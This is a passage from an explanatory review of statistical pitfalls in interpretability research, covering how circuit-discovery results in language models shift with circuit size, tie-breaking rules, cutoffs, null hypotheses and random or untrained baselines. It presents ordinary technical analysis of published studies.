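A third of the surviving circuits had 10 edges, and 27% had 10,000. Even if a 10,000-edge circuit contained every edge of a 10-edge one, their Jaccard index would be only 0.001. By Mahale's counts, one circuit is at least 25 times as large as the other in about 47% of pairs, which limits the index for those pairs to 0.04 or less. The median of 0.04 therefore results largely from the range of sizes, and is weak evidence about whether circuits of similar size share edges.

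Circuit size also explains much of the apparent contradiction between early and late layers. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or more edges led to the same claim, and the totals for each claim imply that it was the one about early layers. These circuits make up about 87% of the specifications that led to that claim. A circuit of 10,000 edges includes almost a third of the model's connections and probably involves nearly every component, so its main group of layers is weak evidence of where the model does the task. It could contain an entire small circuit in the late layers.

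Mahale recognised this problem and tested several alternatives. Changing the boundaries between sparse, moderate and distributed circuits gave flip rates from 0.70 to 0.77, so the choice of boundaries made little difference. When the claim named only the layers, and not the size, the rate fell to 0.573. Also restricting the comparison to circuits with the same number of edges lowered it to 0.271 (95% interval 0.255 to 0.286), still above the limit of 0.20 that Mahale had set in advance. Random circuits of matching sizes gave 0.382, so the discovered circuits carry some information about location.

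The 27.1% average includes circuits of 5,000 and 10,000 edges, which never disagreed, for the uninformative reason just described. Without them, the flip rate for layers alone would be about 45%. Most of the pairs behind that 45% are circuits of 10 edges, which are also a poor test. Accuracy rose with circuit size from 51% to 95%, so the smallest circuits did about as well as guessing between the two names.

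The better evidence comes from circuits of 500 to 2,000 edges, which are closer to the sizes researchers usually report. Even with the number of edges fixed, the full claims about these circuits differed in 43% to 57% of pairs. Some of these differences may reflect near-ties, where a few components can change which group of layers is the largest. But the result supports Mahale's main point that analysts who agree on the size of a circuit can still disagree about where it is.

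All of this concerns one small model and one task. Mahale had planned a replication on Pythia-160M, a model from a different family, but had not run it when the paper appeared.

### Ties between equally scored heads

Some choices are so small that researchers may not realise they have made them. When several heads have the same score and only some fit on the list, the software often takes whichever come first.

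*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* reports how much analysts' choices can matter. The paper compares an ordinary model with a version that has 75% of its weights set to zero. Both have 1,024 heads and were trained to choose steps in simple logical proofs. The paper ranks each model's heads by their number of connections in the extracted circuit, then compares the top ten.

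The two lists shared about eight of ten heads on prompts that both models answered correctly (average Jaccard index 0.666) and about seven on near misses (0.554). But many heads had the same whole-number count. When the researchers broke ties at random, using the same circuits and scores, the indices fell to 0.028 and 0.027, or about half a shared head on average.

The choice of tie rule can change the index. Suppose the same 200 heads tie for first place in both models. Software that takes the first ten in order will choose the same ten for both models, for an index of 1. Two random draws of ten from the 200 will have an average of 0.5 heads in common, for an index of about 0.03.

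A separate ranking by the measured effect of patching each head gave an index of 0.006 between the two models, almost exactly what chance would give. The models may therefore use quite different heads. The study shows that a rule for handling ties can produce most of an apparent agreement, and a bootstrap that used the same rule every time would not reveal this. The study doesn't show that repeated analyses of one model would disagree as much as the two models did.

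Order can also matter without ties. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) ran ACDC several times with the same threshold, changing only the order in which the algorithm considered the heads within each layer. The circuits differed substantially. Since the order has no scientific meaning, a researcher can run the algorithm with several orders and report the variation.

### Detectors that select different heads

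Disagreement between scoring rules is harder to dismiss, because there may be a good reason for each rule. Bayram compared two retrieval-head detectors. One checks whether a head attends most strongly to the hidden fact just before the model answers, and the other measures attention to the fact while the model writes the answer. The sets of heads they selected had a Jaccard index of only 0.22 in Qwen2.5-7B, but 0.47 in OLMo-2-7B, a model of similar size.

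Shorter lists can have no heads in common. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) selected heads for ranking documents by relevance. In Llama-3.1 8B, its top eight heads included none of the top eight from the usual hidden-fact test and three of the top eight from another detector. In Mistral 7B, its top eight included two heads from each of the other two lists.

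One reason is that attention shows where a head reads but doesn't measure what it contributes. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) scores how much a head's output supports the right answer, and compares the contribution from the relevant passage with that from the rest of the text. This finds heads that detectors based on copying miss because the answer does not repeat the passage's wording. On a test of such questions, ablating the method's top heads destroyed performance with fewer heads than any attention-based ranking needed. This is evidence that one detector is better, at least for that task.

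Bayram's main conclusion was about retrieval heads as a group, and it held with both detectors. In Qwen, retrieval heads had smaller query weights (the weights that determine what a head looks for) than other heads, by 0.58 standard deviations with one detector and 0.62 with the other. In OLMo they had larger ones, by 0.28 and 0.45. The direction of the difference in each model also stayed the same for cutoffs from 0.05 to 0.3. The size of the OLMo difference is less certain because it varies considerably with the detector.

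Not every group result was as robust. Bayram also disabled the parts of each selected head that track long distances in the text, then measured how often the model recalled a hidden passphrase. In Mistral, disabling these parts in heads from the first detector lowered accuracy by 0.205, but disabling them in control heads from the same layers left accuracy at only 0.585, so the effect did not seem specific to retrieval heads. With heads from the second detector, accuracy fell to zero, while disabling the same parts in control heads made no difference. Bayram attributes the first result to the first detector's failure to locate the right heads. This is plausible, but each comparison used a single random seed.

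### Widening the cutoff

Han and colleagues grouped 46 tasks by the brain network each draws on in humans and found that tasks in the same group share more neurons. They repeated the analysis at several cutoffs, which is called a threshold sweep.

| Neurons kept for each task | Overlap within groups | Overlap between groups | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
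| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

The difference was significant at every cutoff (p < 0.0001), but the ratio fell from 5.4 to 1.4. Han and colleagues suggest that wider cutoffs include weaker, less specialised neurons that many tasks share, and that large lists overlap more by chance. Chance explains only a little of the decline, because two random selections of 5% of the neurons would have a Jaccard index of about 2.6%, whereas the overlap between groups was 10.2%.

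Ablation showed the same trend in one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B. Disabling the top 0.05% of a task's neurons reduced accuracy on other tasks in its group 12.9 times as much as on tasks outside the group. With the top 5%, the ratio was 2.6. The conclusion that related tasks share more neurons still holds, but a statement such as "more than four times as many" is true only near the chosen cutoff.

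Another conclusion, from *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2026), held over an even wider range of lists. Han, Lim and colleagues studied how models express values such as tradition or achievement, either spontaneously or when prompted. They looked for neurons whose output points in a direction common to both cases, and neurons that favour one case over the other. This required two cutoffs, one for how strongly a neuron's output relates to the value and one for how closely it matches a direction.

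A sweep in Qwen2.5-7B used the top 1%, 15% and 30% of neurons with maximum angles of 15, 30 and 45 degrees. Shared neurons outnumbered those specific to either case in every combination. The angle rule doesn't guarantee this, since it allows the same range of directions for each kind of neuron. But the number of shared neurons ranged from 5,663 to 36,929, so at least 84% of the neurons on the longest shared list were missing from the shortest. The sweep covered only one model and did not test a different way of finding the directions.

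The conclusions that hold up in these studies are about the direction of a difference between groups of components selected under the same rule. Changing the cutoff affects both groups, and replacing a few borderline neurons barely changes an average. These reasons don't apply to claims that a particular head or edge belongs on a list, or to broad descriptions of a single circuit, such as Mahale's claims about early and late layers.

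Even a comparison can fail if an artefact affects both sides, as the tie rule did. The proof study also found a more robust pattern. It ranked models with three kinds of initial training by the size of their circuits, and the order was the same whether it treated the query and key parts of each head together or separately. But for one type of circuit, the order changed between the two strictest of five loss limits. A threshold sweep can therefore reveal a dependence that another robustness check misses.

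### Why a grid of analyses is not a significance test

Social scientists call a study like Mahale's a multiverse analysis, in which researchers run every defensible combination of choices and report how the results vary. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, describe a well-known example, which tested whether hurricanes with more feminine names cause more deaths. Across 1,728 versions of the analysis, the answer depended on choices such as whether to exclude outliers.

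Unlike a significance test, a grid of analyses has no null hypothesis to show what chance alone would produce. A researcher chooses its specifications rather than sampling them at random from all possible analyses, and they usually reuse the same data. Agreement among 90% of them therefore doesn't mean there is a 90% probability that they are right. Linde and colleagues warn of this "illusion of probability", which is especially tempting when a graph shows the results as a smooth curve.

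Mahale avoids part of the problem by calculating no p-values across specifications. The interval of 72.5% to 73.8% for the flip rate describes uncertainty only for this grid of options. But Mahale also proposes that a provider should file a claim only if at least 80%, 90% or 95% of specifications support it, depending on how strict the regulator is. The most common claim has the support of 41.1% of specifications, so it meets none of these thresholds. The thresholds resemble confidence levels, but the share of specifications supporting a claim depends on how many versions of each choice the provider lists. Adding several near-copies of a favourable setting would raise that share without adding any evidence.

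Researchers can test for an effect across all specifications at once, but the test doesn't show whether the specifications agree. *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)* (2026) tests the null hypothesis that an effect is zero in every specification. It uses random sign reversals, as Wessel's test for attention heads did, and applies the same reversals in every specification. Rejecting the null hypothesis means that the effect is present in at least one specification, but not necessarily in most of them.

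Such a test could support the claim that an edge in a circuit has an effect under some metric or kind of ablation. A grid would show which settings select the edge and which leave it out. Linde and colleagues argue that the main reason to run a multiverse analysis is to see which settings give which result, and that counting how many specifications agree tends to hide this.

The count also depends on which specifications are defensible. Linde and colleagues describe a political science study with 3.6 billion specifications, which concluded that findings in the field were fragile. A critic pointed out that many of the specifications violated the assumptions of their own statistical methods, and the results became more stable once most of the unjustified ones were removed. Mahale took every setting from published software, but a combination of published settings can still give a circuit that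 barely performs the task. Repeating the count with only the circuits that reach a minimum accuracy would show how much of the disagreement comes from circuits that a careful analyst would already have rejected.

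## What it means for a selected component to be noise

The choice of null hypothesis can also change an analyst's conclusions. A false selection is a selected component for which the null hypothesis is true, so the rate of false selections depends on which null hypothesis the analyst chooses.

In the earlier example, an edge changes the IOI logit difference by 0.02 on average, with a standard error of 0.005 over 10,000 prompts. The table applies four null hypotheses to this edge, using invented values for comparison.

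| Null hypothesis | Comparison | Is the edge noise? |
|---|---|---|
| Its effect is exactly zero | The estimate is 4 standard errors from zero | No |
| Its effect is no larger than 0.05 | The estimate is 6 standard errors below 0.05 | Yes |
| Its effect is no larger than a random edge's | 99% of the model's edges have effects below 0.01 | No |
| Its effect is no larger than the same method finds in an untrained network | The top edge in most untrained copies has an effect of 0.03 | Yes |

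The data are the same in every row, so a paper that reports "5% false discoveries" needs to state which of these claims would make a discovery false.

### An effect of exactly zero

*Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2020) explains why a null hypothesis of no effect at all is always false for a dense neural network. Its output is a fixed function of all its inputs, so changing any input changes the output, if only in the last decimal places.

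The argument was about input features, such as the words in a review, but it also applies to components. Replacing a head's output changes the final logits at least slightly on almost every prompt. The increases and decreases could cancel exactly when averaged over all prompts, but only by coincidence.

Exact zeros do occur in special cases. In the IOI example, the clean and corrupted prompts are identical up to the second "John". GPT-2 processes each word using only the text before it, so patching a component at an earlier position changes nothing. A method that treats each component as a separate copy at every position will therefore have many edges with no effect.

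For the rest, whether a result is significant depends mostly on the number of prompts. Suppose the true average effects of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, and each edge's effect has a standard deviation of 0.1 across prompts. The table shows the share of edges that would pass a test at the 5% level.

| Prompts | Edges that pass without correction | Edges that pass a Bonferroni correction |
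|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17% | 0.07% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 85% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 95% | 88% |

No edge in this example has an effect of exactly zero, so none of these selections is false, and the false discovery rate is 0% even when the "circuit" contains 95% of the model. Correcting for multiple tests delays this outcome but does not prevent it.

Burns and colleagues replace the exact-zero hypothesis with a comparison. They use a generative model to fill in a feature with plausible alternatives, such as a different patch of background in a photograph. They then check whether the network's original output is unusual among the outputs for the altered inputs. With K alternatives, the p-value is

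p = (1 + number of alternatives with an output at least as extreme as the original) / (K + 1).

A classifier gave the label "impala" a probability of 0.904 for a photograph of two impala. Replacing the animal on the left lowered this to 0.898, and replacing the one on the right lowered it to 0.307. A faster version of the test, which uses one alternative per feature, selected only the animal on the right.

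For circuits, the alternatives could be a head's outputs on other prompts. But the formula uses only the rank of the original output, so it sets no minimum size for the head's influence. If that influence shrank to a thousandth of its size without changing the order of the outputs, the p-value would stay the same.

### An effect too small to matter

A researcher who wants to exclude trivial effects can put a minimum size, δ, into the null hypothesis:

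H₀: |μ| ≤ δ,

where μ is the component's average effect over all prompts of the relevant kind. If m is the average effect in the sample and SE is its standard error, the p-value is

p = Φ(−(|m| − δ)/SE) + Φ(−(|m| + δ)/SE),

where Φ is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of a point. This is the probability of an average at least as far from zero as m when the true effect is exactly δ. The second term is usually negligible, so the test in practice measures how many standard errors the estimate lies beyond the minimum.

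Suppose the minimum effect δ is 0.05 logits, and an edge's effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 logits over 1,000 prompts, which gives a standard error of 0.016. An estimate of 0.10 is 3.2 standard errors above δ, with a p-value of 0.0008. An estimate of 0.06 is 0.6 standard errors above δ, with a p-value of 0.26, even though it differs significantly from zero (p = 0.00015). The usual corrections for multiple testing also work with these p-values.

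Adding prompts now makes the selection more accurate instead of enlarging it indefinitely. In the example with 32,491 edges, about 4.6% have a true effect larger than 0.02. If δ is 0.02, the share of edges that pass without correction rises from 1.0% with 100 prompts to 4.0% with 100,000, and approaches 4.6% as the number of prompts grows.

An effect that fails this test is not necessarily negligible. To show that it is, the researcher can check whether its 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and δ, which is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level. For the edge with an estimate of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.005, the interval runs from 0.012 to 0.028, so the effect is smaller than 0.05. For the edge with an estimate of 0.06, the interval runs from 0.034 to 0.086, so the effect could be smaller or larger than 0.05.

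δ is hard to choose. A minimum of 0.05 is only 1.4% of GPT-2 small's average IOI logit difference of 3.56. But 200 edges that each contributed 0.02 would together contribute 4 logits if their effects added up, which is more than the whole difference. Every member of an important group can therefore count as noise when the minimum applies to single components. The researcher can guard against this by ablating all the rejected components together.

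### No better than a random circuit

Comparing components with random ones avoids having to choose a minimum effect in logits. Shi and colleagues developed this approach for whole circuits. They tested six circuits from earlier work, two of which they knew to be correct because a compiler called Tracr had built the models from short programs. One program reverses a sequence, and the other calculates the proportion of tokens that are "x".

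Researchers had discovered the other four circuits in trained models. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits are in GPT-2 small. The induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence, is in a two-layer model, and the Docstring circuit, which completes Python documentation, is in a four-layer model.

Shi and colleagues began with three strict tests that treat the circuit as correct unless the data contradict it.

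- *Equivalence.* If the circuit performs the task as well as the full model, each should score higher on about half of the prompts. The null hypothesis is that the circuit wins on 40% to 60% of them.
- *Independence.* If the circuit does all the work, the rest of the model should contain no information about the task. The null hypothesis is that the scores of the remaining model are statistically independent of the full model's scores.
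- *Minimality.* The circuit should contain no unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges, and measured how much the score changed. They repeated this 1,000 or 10,000 times, depending on the circuit. The null hypothesis for each original edge is that removing it matters more than removing at least 90% of these random edges.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
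|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr (both) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Unclear |

The paper's own version of this table is confusing. According to its caption, a tick marks a rejected null hypothesis, but rejection counts against the circuit in all three tests, and the text treats circuits with ticks as having passed. A tick must therefore mean that the test did not reject the null hypothesis. Docstring also passes the minimality test in the table and main text, but an appendix lists only the induction and Tracr circuits as passing and reports that fewer than half of Docstring's edges stand out from random ones.

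None of the discovered circuits came close to passing the equivalence test. The IOI circuit outscored the full model on 24% of prompts, and the others did so on 3% to 10%. But this test doesn't measure the size of the difference. A circuit that always scored slightly below the full model would fail, and one that scored far above it on half the prompts and far below it on the rest would pass.

Passes are harder to interpret than failures, because a test with too few prompts may fail to detect a real problem. Suppose a circuit outscores the model on only 30% of all prompts. It would pass the equivalence test about two thirds of the time with a sample of 50 prompts, but would almost always fail with 500. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often their tests miss such problems. The induction circuit's pass for independence (p = 0.67) could mean either that the circuit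 contains everything relevant or that the test was too weak to detect what is missing.

They also ran two less strict tests, which compare the circuit with 100 random circuits made of random paths from the model's input to its output. The sufficiency test compares how closely the circuits reproduce the full model's scores. Its null hypothesis is that the discovered circuit beats fewer than 90% of random circuits, so the circuit has to beat at least 96 of the 100 to pass at the 5% level.

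The discovered IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The discovered induction and Docstring circuits beat random circuits containing 30% of the edges. Chance selection is therefore a very poor explanation of any of the four circuits as a whole.

Yet when Shi and colleagues removed edges starting with the least important, they could delete about half of the Greater-Than circuit's edges and about a fifth of the IOI circuit's without making either circuit less faithful. So a circuit can be far better than random even when many of its edges are unnecessary.

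Both results can be true. Suppose a discovered circuit has 40 essential edges and 100 that do nothing. A random circuit that includes each of the model's edges with 90% probability will contain all 40 essential ones only 1.5% of the time. The discovered circuit would therefore beat nearly all such circuits, even though 71% of its edges are useless. The sufficiency test rejects the claim that the circuit is random, but it doesn't limit the share of random edges in it.

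An edge that Shi and colleagues could delete isn't necessarily noise in the full model, because another edge may be able to perform the same function.

In the partial-necessity test, Shi and colleagues removed each discovered circuit from the model and compared the damage with that from removing a random circuit of the same size. When the random circuits used only edges outside the discovered circuit, removing each of the four discovered circuits did significantly more damage. When the random circuits could include any edge in the model, the Docstring circuit no longer passed the test.

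Strangely, this measure also showed that removing the discovered circuit for IOI and Greater-Than did more damage than removing the entire model. This happened when Shi and colleagues replaced activations with those from a corrupted prompt, but not when they replaced them with zeros. Replacing every activation gives the model's answer to the corrupted prompt, while replacing only those in the circuit mixes two computations, which may push the answer further away. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

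Comparing an individual edge with random edges can also be too weak a test when nearly all random edges do nothing. In the Docstring model, removing a random edge had almost no effect, so an edge in the original circuit could stand out with an effect only slightly different from zero. Shi and colleagues described this circuit as minimal, but found that they could remove a few of its edges without affecting faithfulness.

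### What the random heads have in common with the selected ones

The result of a random comparison also depends on which components can enter the random sets. Removing a head in an early layer may do more damage than removing one in a late layer, whatever the heads' functions, so many studies draw their random heads from the same layers as the selected ones. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, the October 2026 study of a model that accepts images, tests how much this matching affects the result.

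The study selected 12 sets of 100 heads by how much attention they paid to a relevant part of an image. Each set came from a different combination of question type, image collection and text position. To measure each set's necessity, the study stopped the heads from attending to the image and recorded how far the probability of the right answer fell, minus the fall for an unrelated image. To measure steering, it forced the heads to attend to one part of the image and compared the effect of choosing the right part with that of choosing a wrong one.

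The necessity results were clear for some sets of heads. The two highest-scoring sets scored 0.116 and 0.126, while 250 random sets from the same layers averaged almost exactly zero. The difference remained when the random heads also matched the selected heads in their attention to images. The 100 heads with the most attention to images scored −0.002, so attention to images does not by itself make a head necessary.

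On steering, by contrast, none of the 12 sets was significantly better than random heads from the same layers (p ≥ 0.14). One of the two sets with high necessity scores had a steering score of 0.148, and its random sets averaged 0.147. A researcher who had tested only steering would have concluded that the selection was no better than chance.

When the study also matched the random heads on attention to images, four of the 12 sets steered better than all 20 of their random sets. It is unclear why matching changed the result, because attention to images explained only about 3% of the variation in the random sets' steering scores. The match was also imperfect, since the selected heads attended more to images than the random ones available for comparison. A pilot experiment suggested that several sets might do better than random heads when steering is weaker, so the result may also depend on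 steering strength.

A single random set would have been almost useless for judging steering, because scores for individual random sets from the same layers ranged from −0.34 to 0.84. A selected set with a score of 0.15 could have looked much better or much worse than random, depending on which random set was drawn. Two earlier studies of visual heads each used only one random set.

Even with 20 random sets, a researcher can draw only limited conclusions. If the selected set beats all 20, the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, and a Bonferroni correction for 12 comparisons would raise this to 0.57. With 250 random sets, the lowest possible p-value is 0.004, or 0.048 after correction.

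The study reports that only the two highest-scoring sets were significantly necessary after correction with Holm's method, a slightly less strict version of Bonferroni. They were also the only two compared with 250 random sets. Several others scored higher than all 20 random sets they were compared with, but with only 20, no score could have been significant after correction. Their failure to reach significance is therefore weak evidence that they are noise.

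### No better than an untrained network

Random heads from a trained model still belong to a network that has learned the task. Researchers can instead apply the whole discovery method to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the method finds an equally convincing explanation there, the original finding may reflect the method more than the trained model.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue for this comparison in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. Three of the paper's four authors also wrote the bootstrap study of EAP-IG circuits. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis found voxels whose activity significantly predicted the emotional situations. The researchers had tested many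 voxels without correcting for multiple comparisons.

According to Méloux and colleagues, earlier studies have found similar results for many interpretability methods:

- Maps of the pixels that matter to an image classifier can still look plausible after someone randomises the classifier's weights.
- Classifiers trained on a random network's activations, known as probes, can recover linguistic information.
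- Sparse autoencoders can find apparently meaningful features in random transformers.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks small enough to list every candidate explanation and found that several circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues, who cite the paper, report that this happened even in random networks.

For their own demonstration, they ran 300 film reviews through BERT, a language model, with random weights and averaged its activations over each review. Several of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

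Random weights can produce such results because they scramble the input without erasing it. Reviews that contain "dull" still tend to have different activations from those that contain "superb". A probe can learn this difference even though the network has not learned to distinguish praise from criticism.

To test a finding, Méloux and colleagues propose the following procedure.

1. Choose a measure of how good the explanation is, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness.
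2. Apply the method to the trained network and record the measure.
3. Randomise the network's weights, apply the same method, and record the measure again.
4. Repeat the third step B times.

The p-value is (1 + the number of random networks that do at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1).

Three experiments with probes each compared a trained model with 20 random networks. When the probes predicted the sentiment of reviews, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. When they predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. When probes predicted the locations of named places from Pythia-160M's activations, the final layers did clearly better than the random networks.

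BERT's layers may still contain something learned about sentiment, even though the sentiment result was not significant. With 20 random networks, a layer has to beat all of them to reach the 5% level. The advantage over random networks grew in the later layers and might become significant if more random networks were used. Twenty are also too few for any layer to reach significance after a Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers.

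The experiments also used different kinds of random network. For place names, Méloux and colleagues kept the trained word embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) and randomised only the layers above them. This tests what the layers add to the information already in the embeddings, whereas randomising everything tests what the whole model has learned.

These experiments tested probes, and applying the test to a circuit raises further problems. An untrained GPT-2 small would have almost no preference between "Mary" and "John", so patching its heads would change the logit difference very little. Nearly any head in the trained model could have a larger effect than that. Dividing each effect by the model's total logit difference would put the two models on the same scale, but the result would be unstable when the total was close to zero.

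The proposed test also evaluates the explanation as a whole. To test individual heads, a researcher could record the highest head score in each random network and require a selected head to exceed nearly all of these scores. This would account for the search through 144 heads, as Wessel's permutation test does. But the problem of scale would remain, and a head with a general function, such as attending to the previous word, could still pass because training made it useful for almost every task.

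Méloux and colleagues themselves describe avoiding dead-salmon results as a very low bar. Correcting for multiple comparisons could fix the problem in the salmon study, but they argue that interpretability has a deeper one. Even with unlimited data, several explanations may fit a network equally well, and a comparison with random networks cannot distinguish between them.

### False selections when the true circuit is known

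All four null hypotheses substitute for comparing a selected circuit with the true one. Researchers can make that comparison directly if they build the model themselves. Tracr's compiled models allow this, but most of their weights and activations are zero, unlike those of an ordinary model.

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained more realistic models with known circuits. They assigned each step of a program to particular heads or MLPs, called nodes, and trained the transformer so that patching those nodes had the same effect as changing the corresponding step. They also penalised the model whenever patching any other node changed its answer. The collection has 85 models based on compiled programs and one based on a simplified IOI circuit.

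Training almost completely separated the nodes inside the circuit from those outside it. In the 17 models that Gupta and colleagues examined most closely, patching a node outside the circuit changed the output on at most 9% of inputs, and usually on none, while patching a node inside it often changed the output on every input.

That separation depended on the kind of ablation. In one model, when Gupta and colleagues set nodes to zero instead of patching them, half the nodes outside the circuit changed the output on at least 75% of inputs. The training had allowed these nodes to contribute a constant amount, which patching preserves and zeroing removes. They carry no information about the input, but the model still depends on their usual output. Whether they count as noise depends on whether a researcher wants the circuit to include every node the model depends on or only those that carry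 information about the input.

Nodes that seem inert individually can also matter together. In another model, Gupta and colleagues removed every node outside the circuit and found that 28.9% of outputs matched the originals to within an error of 0.1, and 84.1% to within 0.25. The choice of a minimum effect therefore still matters even when the true circuit is known.

Gupta and colleagues used the collection to compare discovery methods across all possible cutoffs. ACDC and EAP-IG were about equally good at ranking true edges above others, and ordinary EAP was worse. But even a method that ranks edges well can select mostly false ones. When edges outside the circuit far outnumber those inside it, they can make up most of the selection even if only a small share of them pass the cutoff.

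Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) counted the errors directly in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*. They introduced CircuitLasso, which predicts each component's activity from earlier components with a lasso regression and keeps the connections with nonzero weights. They compared it with EAP and EAP-IG on InterpBench models. The paper calls the figures below rates, but the figures add up as average numbers of edges per model.

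| Method | False edges selected | True edges missed |
|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 0.44 | 1.90 |
| EAP-IG | 0.54 | 1.65 |
| EAP | 0.85 | about 2.2 |

By this count, the methods falsely select less than one edge per model and miss two to four times as many. This is encouraging, although the share of selected edges that are false also depends on the size of each circuit.

The IOI model may have been much harder than the others. CircuitLasso averaged 3.2 total errors, EAP-IG 3.0 and EAP 3.6 across the 16 models based on compiled programs and the IOI model. These averages are higher than the sums in the table. If the table leaves out the IOI model, that model must account for roughly 13 to 16 errors with each method. The averages do not show how many of these were false selections.

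False selections are likely to be more common in ordinary language models than in the InterpBench models, which are very small and each perform only one task. Training also made the nodes outside the InterpBench circuits almost completely inert, so the exact-zero null hypothesis is close to true for those nodes. For 11 of the 16 models based on compiled programs, each method made the same number of errors in all three of its trials. EAP-IG circuits in GPT-2 small and Llama varied far more when Méloux, Portet and Peyrard resampled the prompts.

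The benchmark might also overstate the errors that some methods, such as EAP, make elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues found that their models had unusually small gradients, which may explain why EAP did poorly. They treat the benchmark as a minimum requirement, since a method that cannot find circuits in these models is unlikely to succeed in larger ones. A low error rate on the benchmark is much weaker evidence that a method will succeed in larger models.

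Circuits worked out by hand in ordinary models cannot fully replace a known answer. On 10,000 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, Gupta and colleagues found that some nodes outside Wang and colleagues' circuit had larger effects than some nodes inside it. If a discovery method selected one of these outside nodes, it would count as a false selection when judged against the published circuit, even though the published circuit might be missing that node.

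## Whether different circuits describe the same mechanism

A known circuit shows which selections are false only if no other circuit in the model does the task equally well. Suppose a task takes ten steps, and either of two edges can perform each step. A pruning algorithm that keeps one edge per step, more or less at random, could return any of 1,024 circuits. Two runs would share five of their ten edges on average, giving a Jaccard index of about one third, but none of the selected edges would be false.

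The index would be the same if only one edge in each pair did anything and the algorithm still chose at random. In that case, half of the selected edges would be false positives. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to test what the different circuits do.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task the same and varied how common the words were. The model reads five words, a target word, ten distracting words and the first five words again, and should then produce the target. Four sets of prompts each used words from a single frequency band, and a fifth set mixed the bands. Typical words in the rarest band appear two or three times per million tokens of the models' training text, and those in the most common band appear about 100 times.

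The researchers ran ACDC on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model and each kind of prompt, they generated three datasets with new words and found a circuit from each, for a total of 75 circuits. They chose one pruning threshold per model using separate validation prompts, then evaluated each circuit on 225 test prompts.

In the four larger models, the circuits averaged 88% to 96% accuracy, compared with 96% to 99% for the full models. Removing a circuit's edges from the model lowered accuracy to almost zero. Every circuit also beat 100 random sets with the same number of edges, but this is a weak comparison because random edges may not connect the model's input to its output.

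The table shows how much the circuits overlapped. It also shows how many percentage points of accuracy a band's circuit gained over a core containing only the edges found for all five kinds of prompt.

| Model | Jaccard, same band | Jaccard, different bands | Gain on own band | Gain on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
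| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

Circuits from different bands overlapped only slightly less than circuits from the same band, so most of the variation was unrelated to word frequency. The overlap was much lower in the larger models, but ACDC also used fewer prompts there (256 in the two smallest models and 64 in the largest), so sampling error may explain part of the decline.

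### Edges that help on every kind of prompt

The extra edges in a circuit for rare words helped almost as much with common words, which suggests that they are not machinery that only rare words need. The gain on other bands was 81% of the gain on a circuit's own band in the smallest model and 93% to 97% in the others. Adding the same number of random edges gained only 1 to 3 points.

The added edges probably included some shared by two or more bands, although the paper describes them as found for one band only. The gains match the whole gap between the core and the full circuit in all five models, and single-band edges contributed almost nothing in a separate analysis. The table is better evidence that whole circuits work across bands than that single-band edges do.

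The edges found for all five kinds of prompt did not form a working circuit by themselves in the larger models. They kept 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70M but only 14% in Pythia-1.4B. Adding the edges found for at least three of the five kinds closed at least 99% of the gap in every model above 70 million parameters. The edges found for only one kind were mostly borderline. EAP-IG, which scores edges independently of ACDC, left 59% to 84% of them out of a list of the same length, compared with 20% to 32% of the edges found for all five.

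These results fit the idea of interchangeable edges, but the circuits were not all equally complete. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common bands, while circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones, about 11 points below the rarer bands' own circuits. The rarer bands' circuits were about a fifth larger, so some of the edges missing from the smaller circuits matter.

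Circuits also kept a small advantage on their own bands, of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points depending on the model. The advantage was statistically significant in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues estimate that their test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 points, though this is approximate because the 15 comparisons for each model come from only three sets of data.

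They attribute the remaining advantage to the kind of ablation, because the advantage disappeared when they replaced activations with zeros. But zeroing activations reduced the three largest models' accuracy to near chance, which left almost nothing to compare. When they used average activations instead, the advantage was not significant, but the estimates for those three models were 4.8 to 6.9 points, larger than in the main test. Modest specialisation is therefore still possible.

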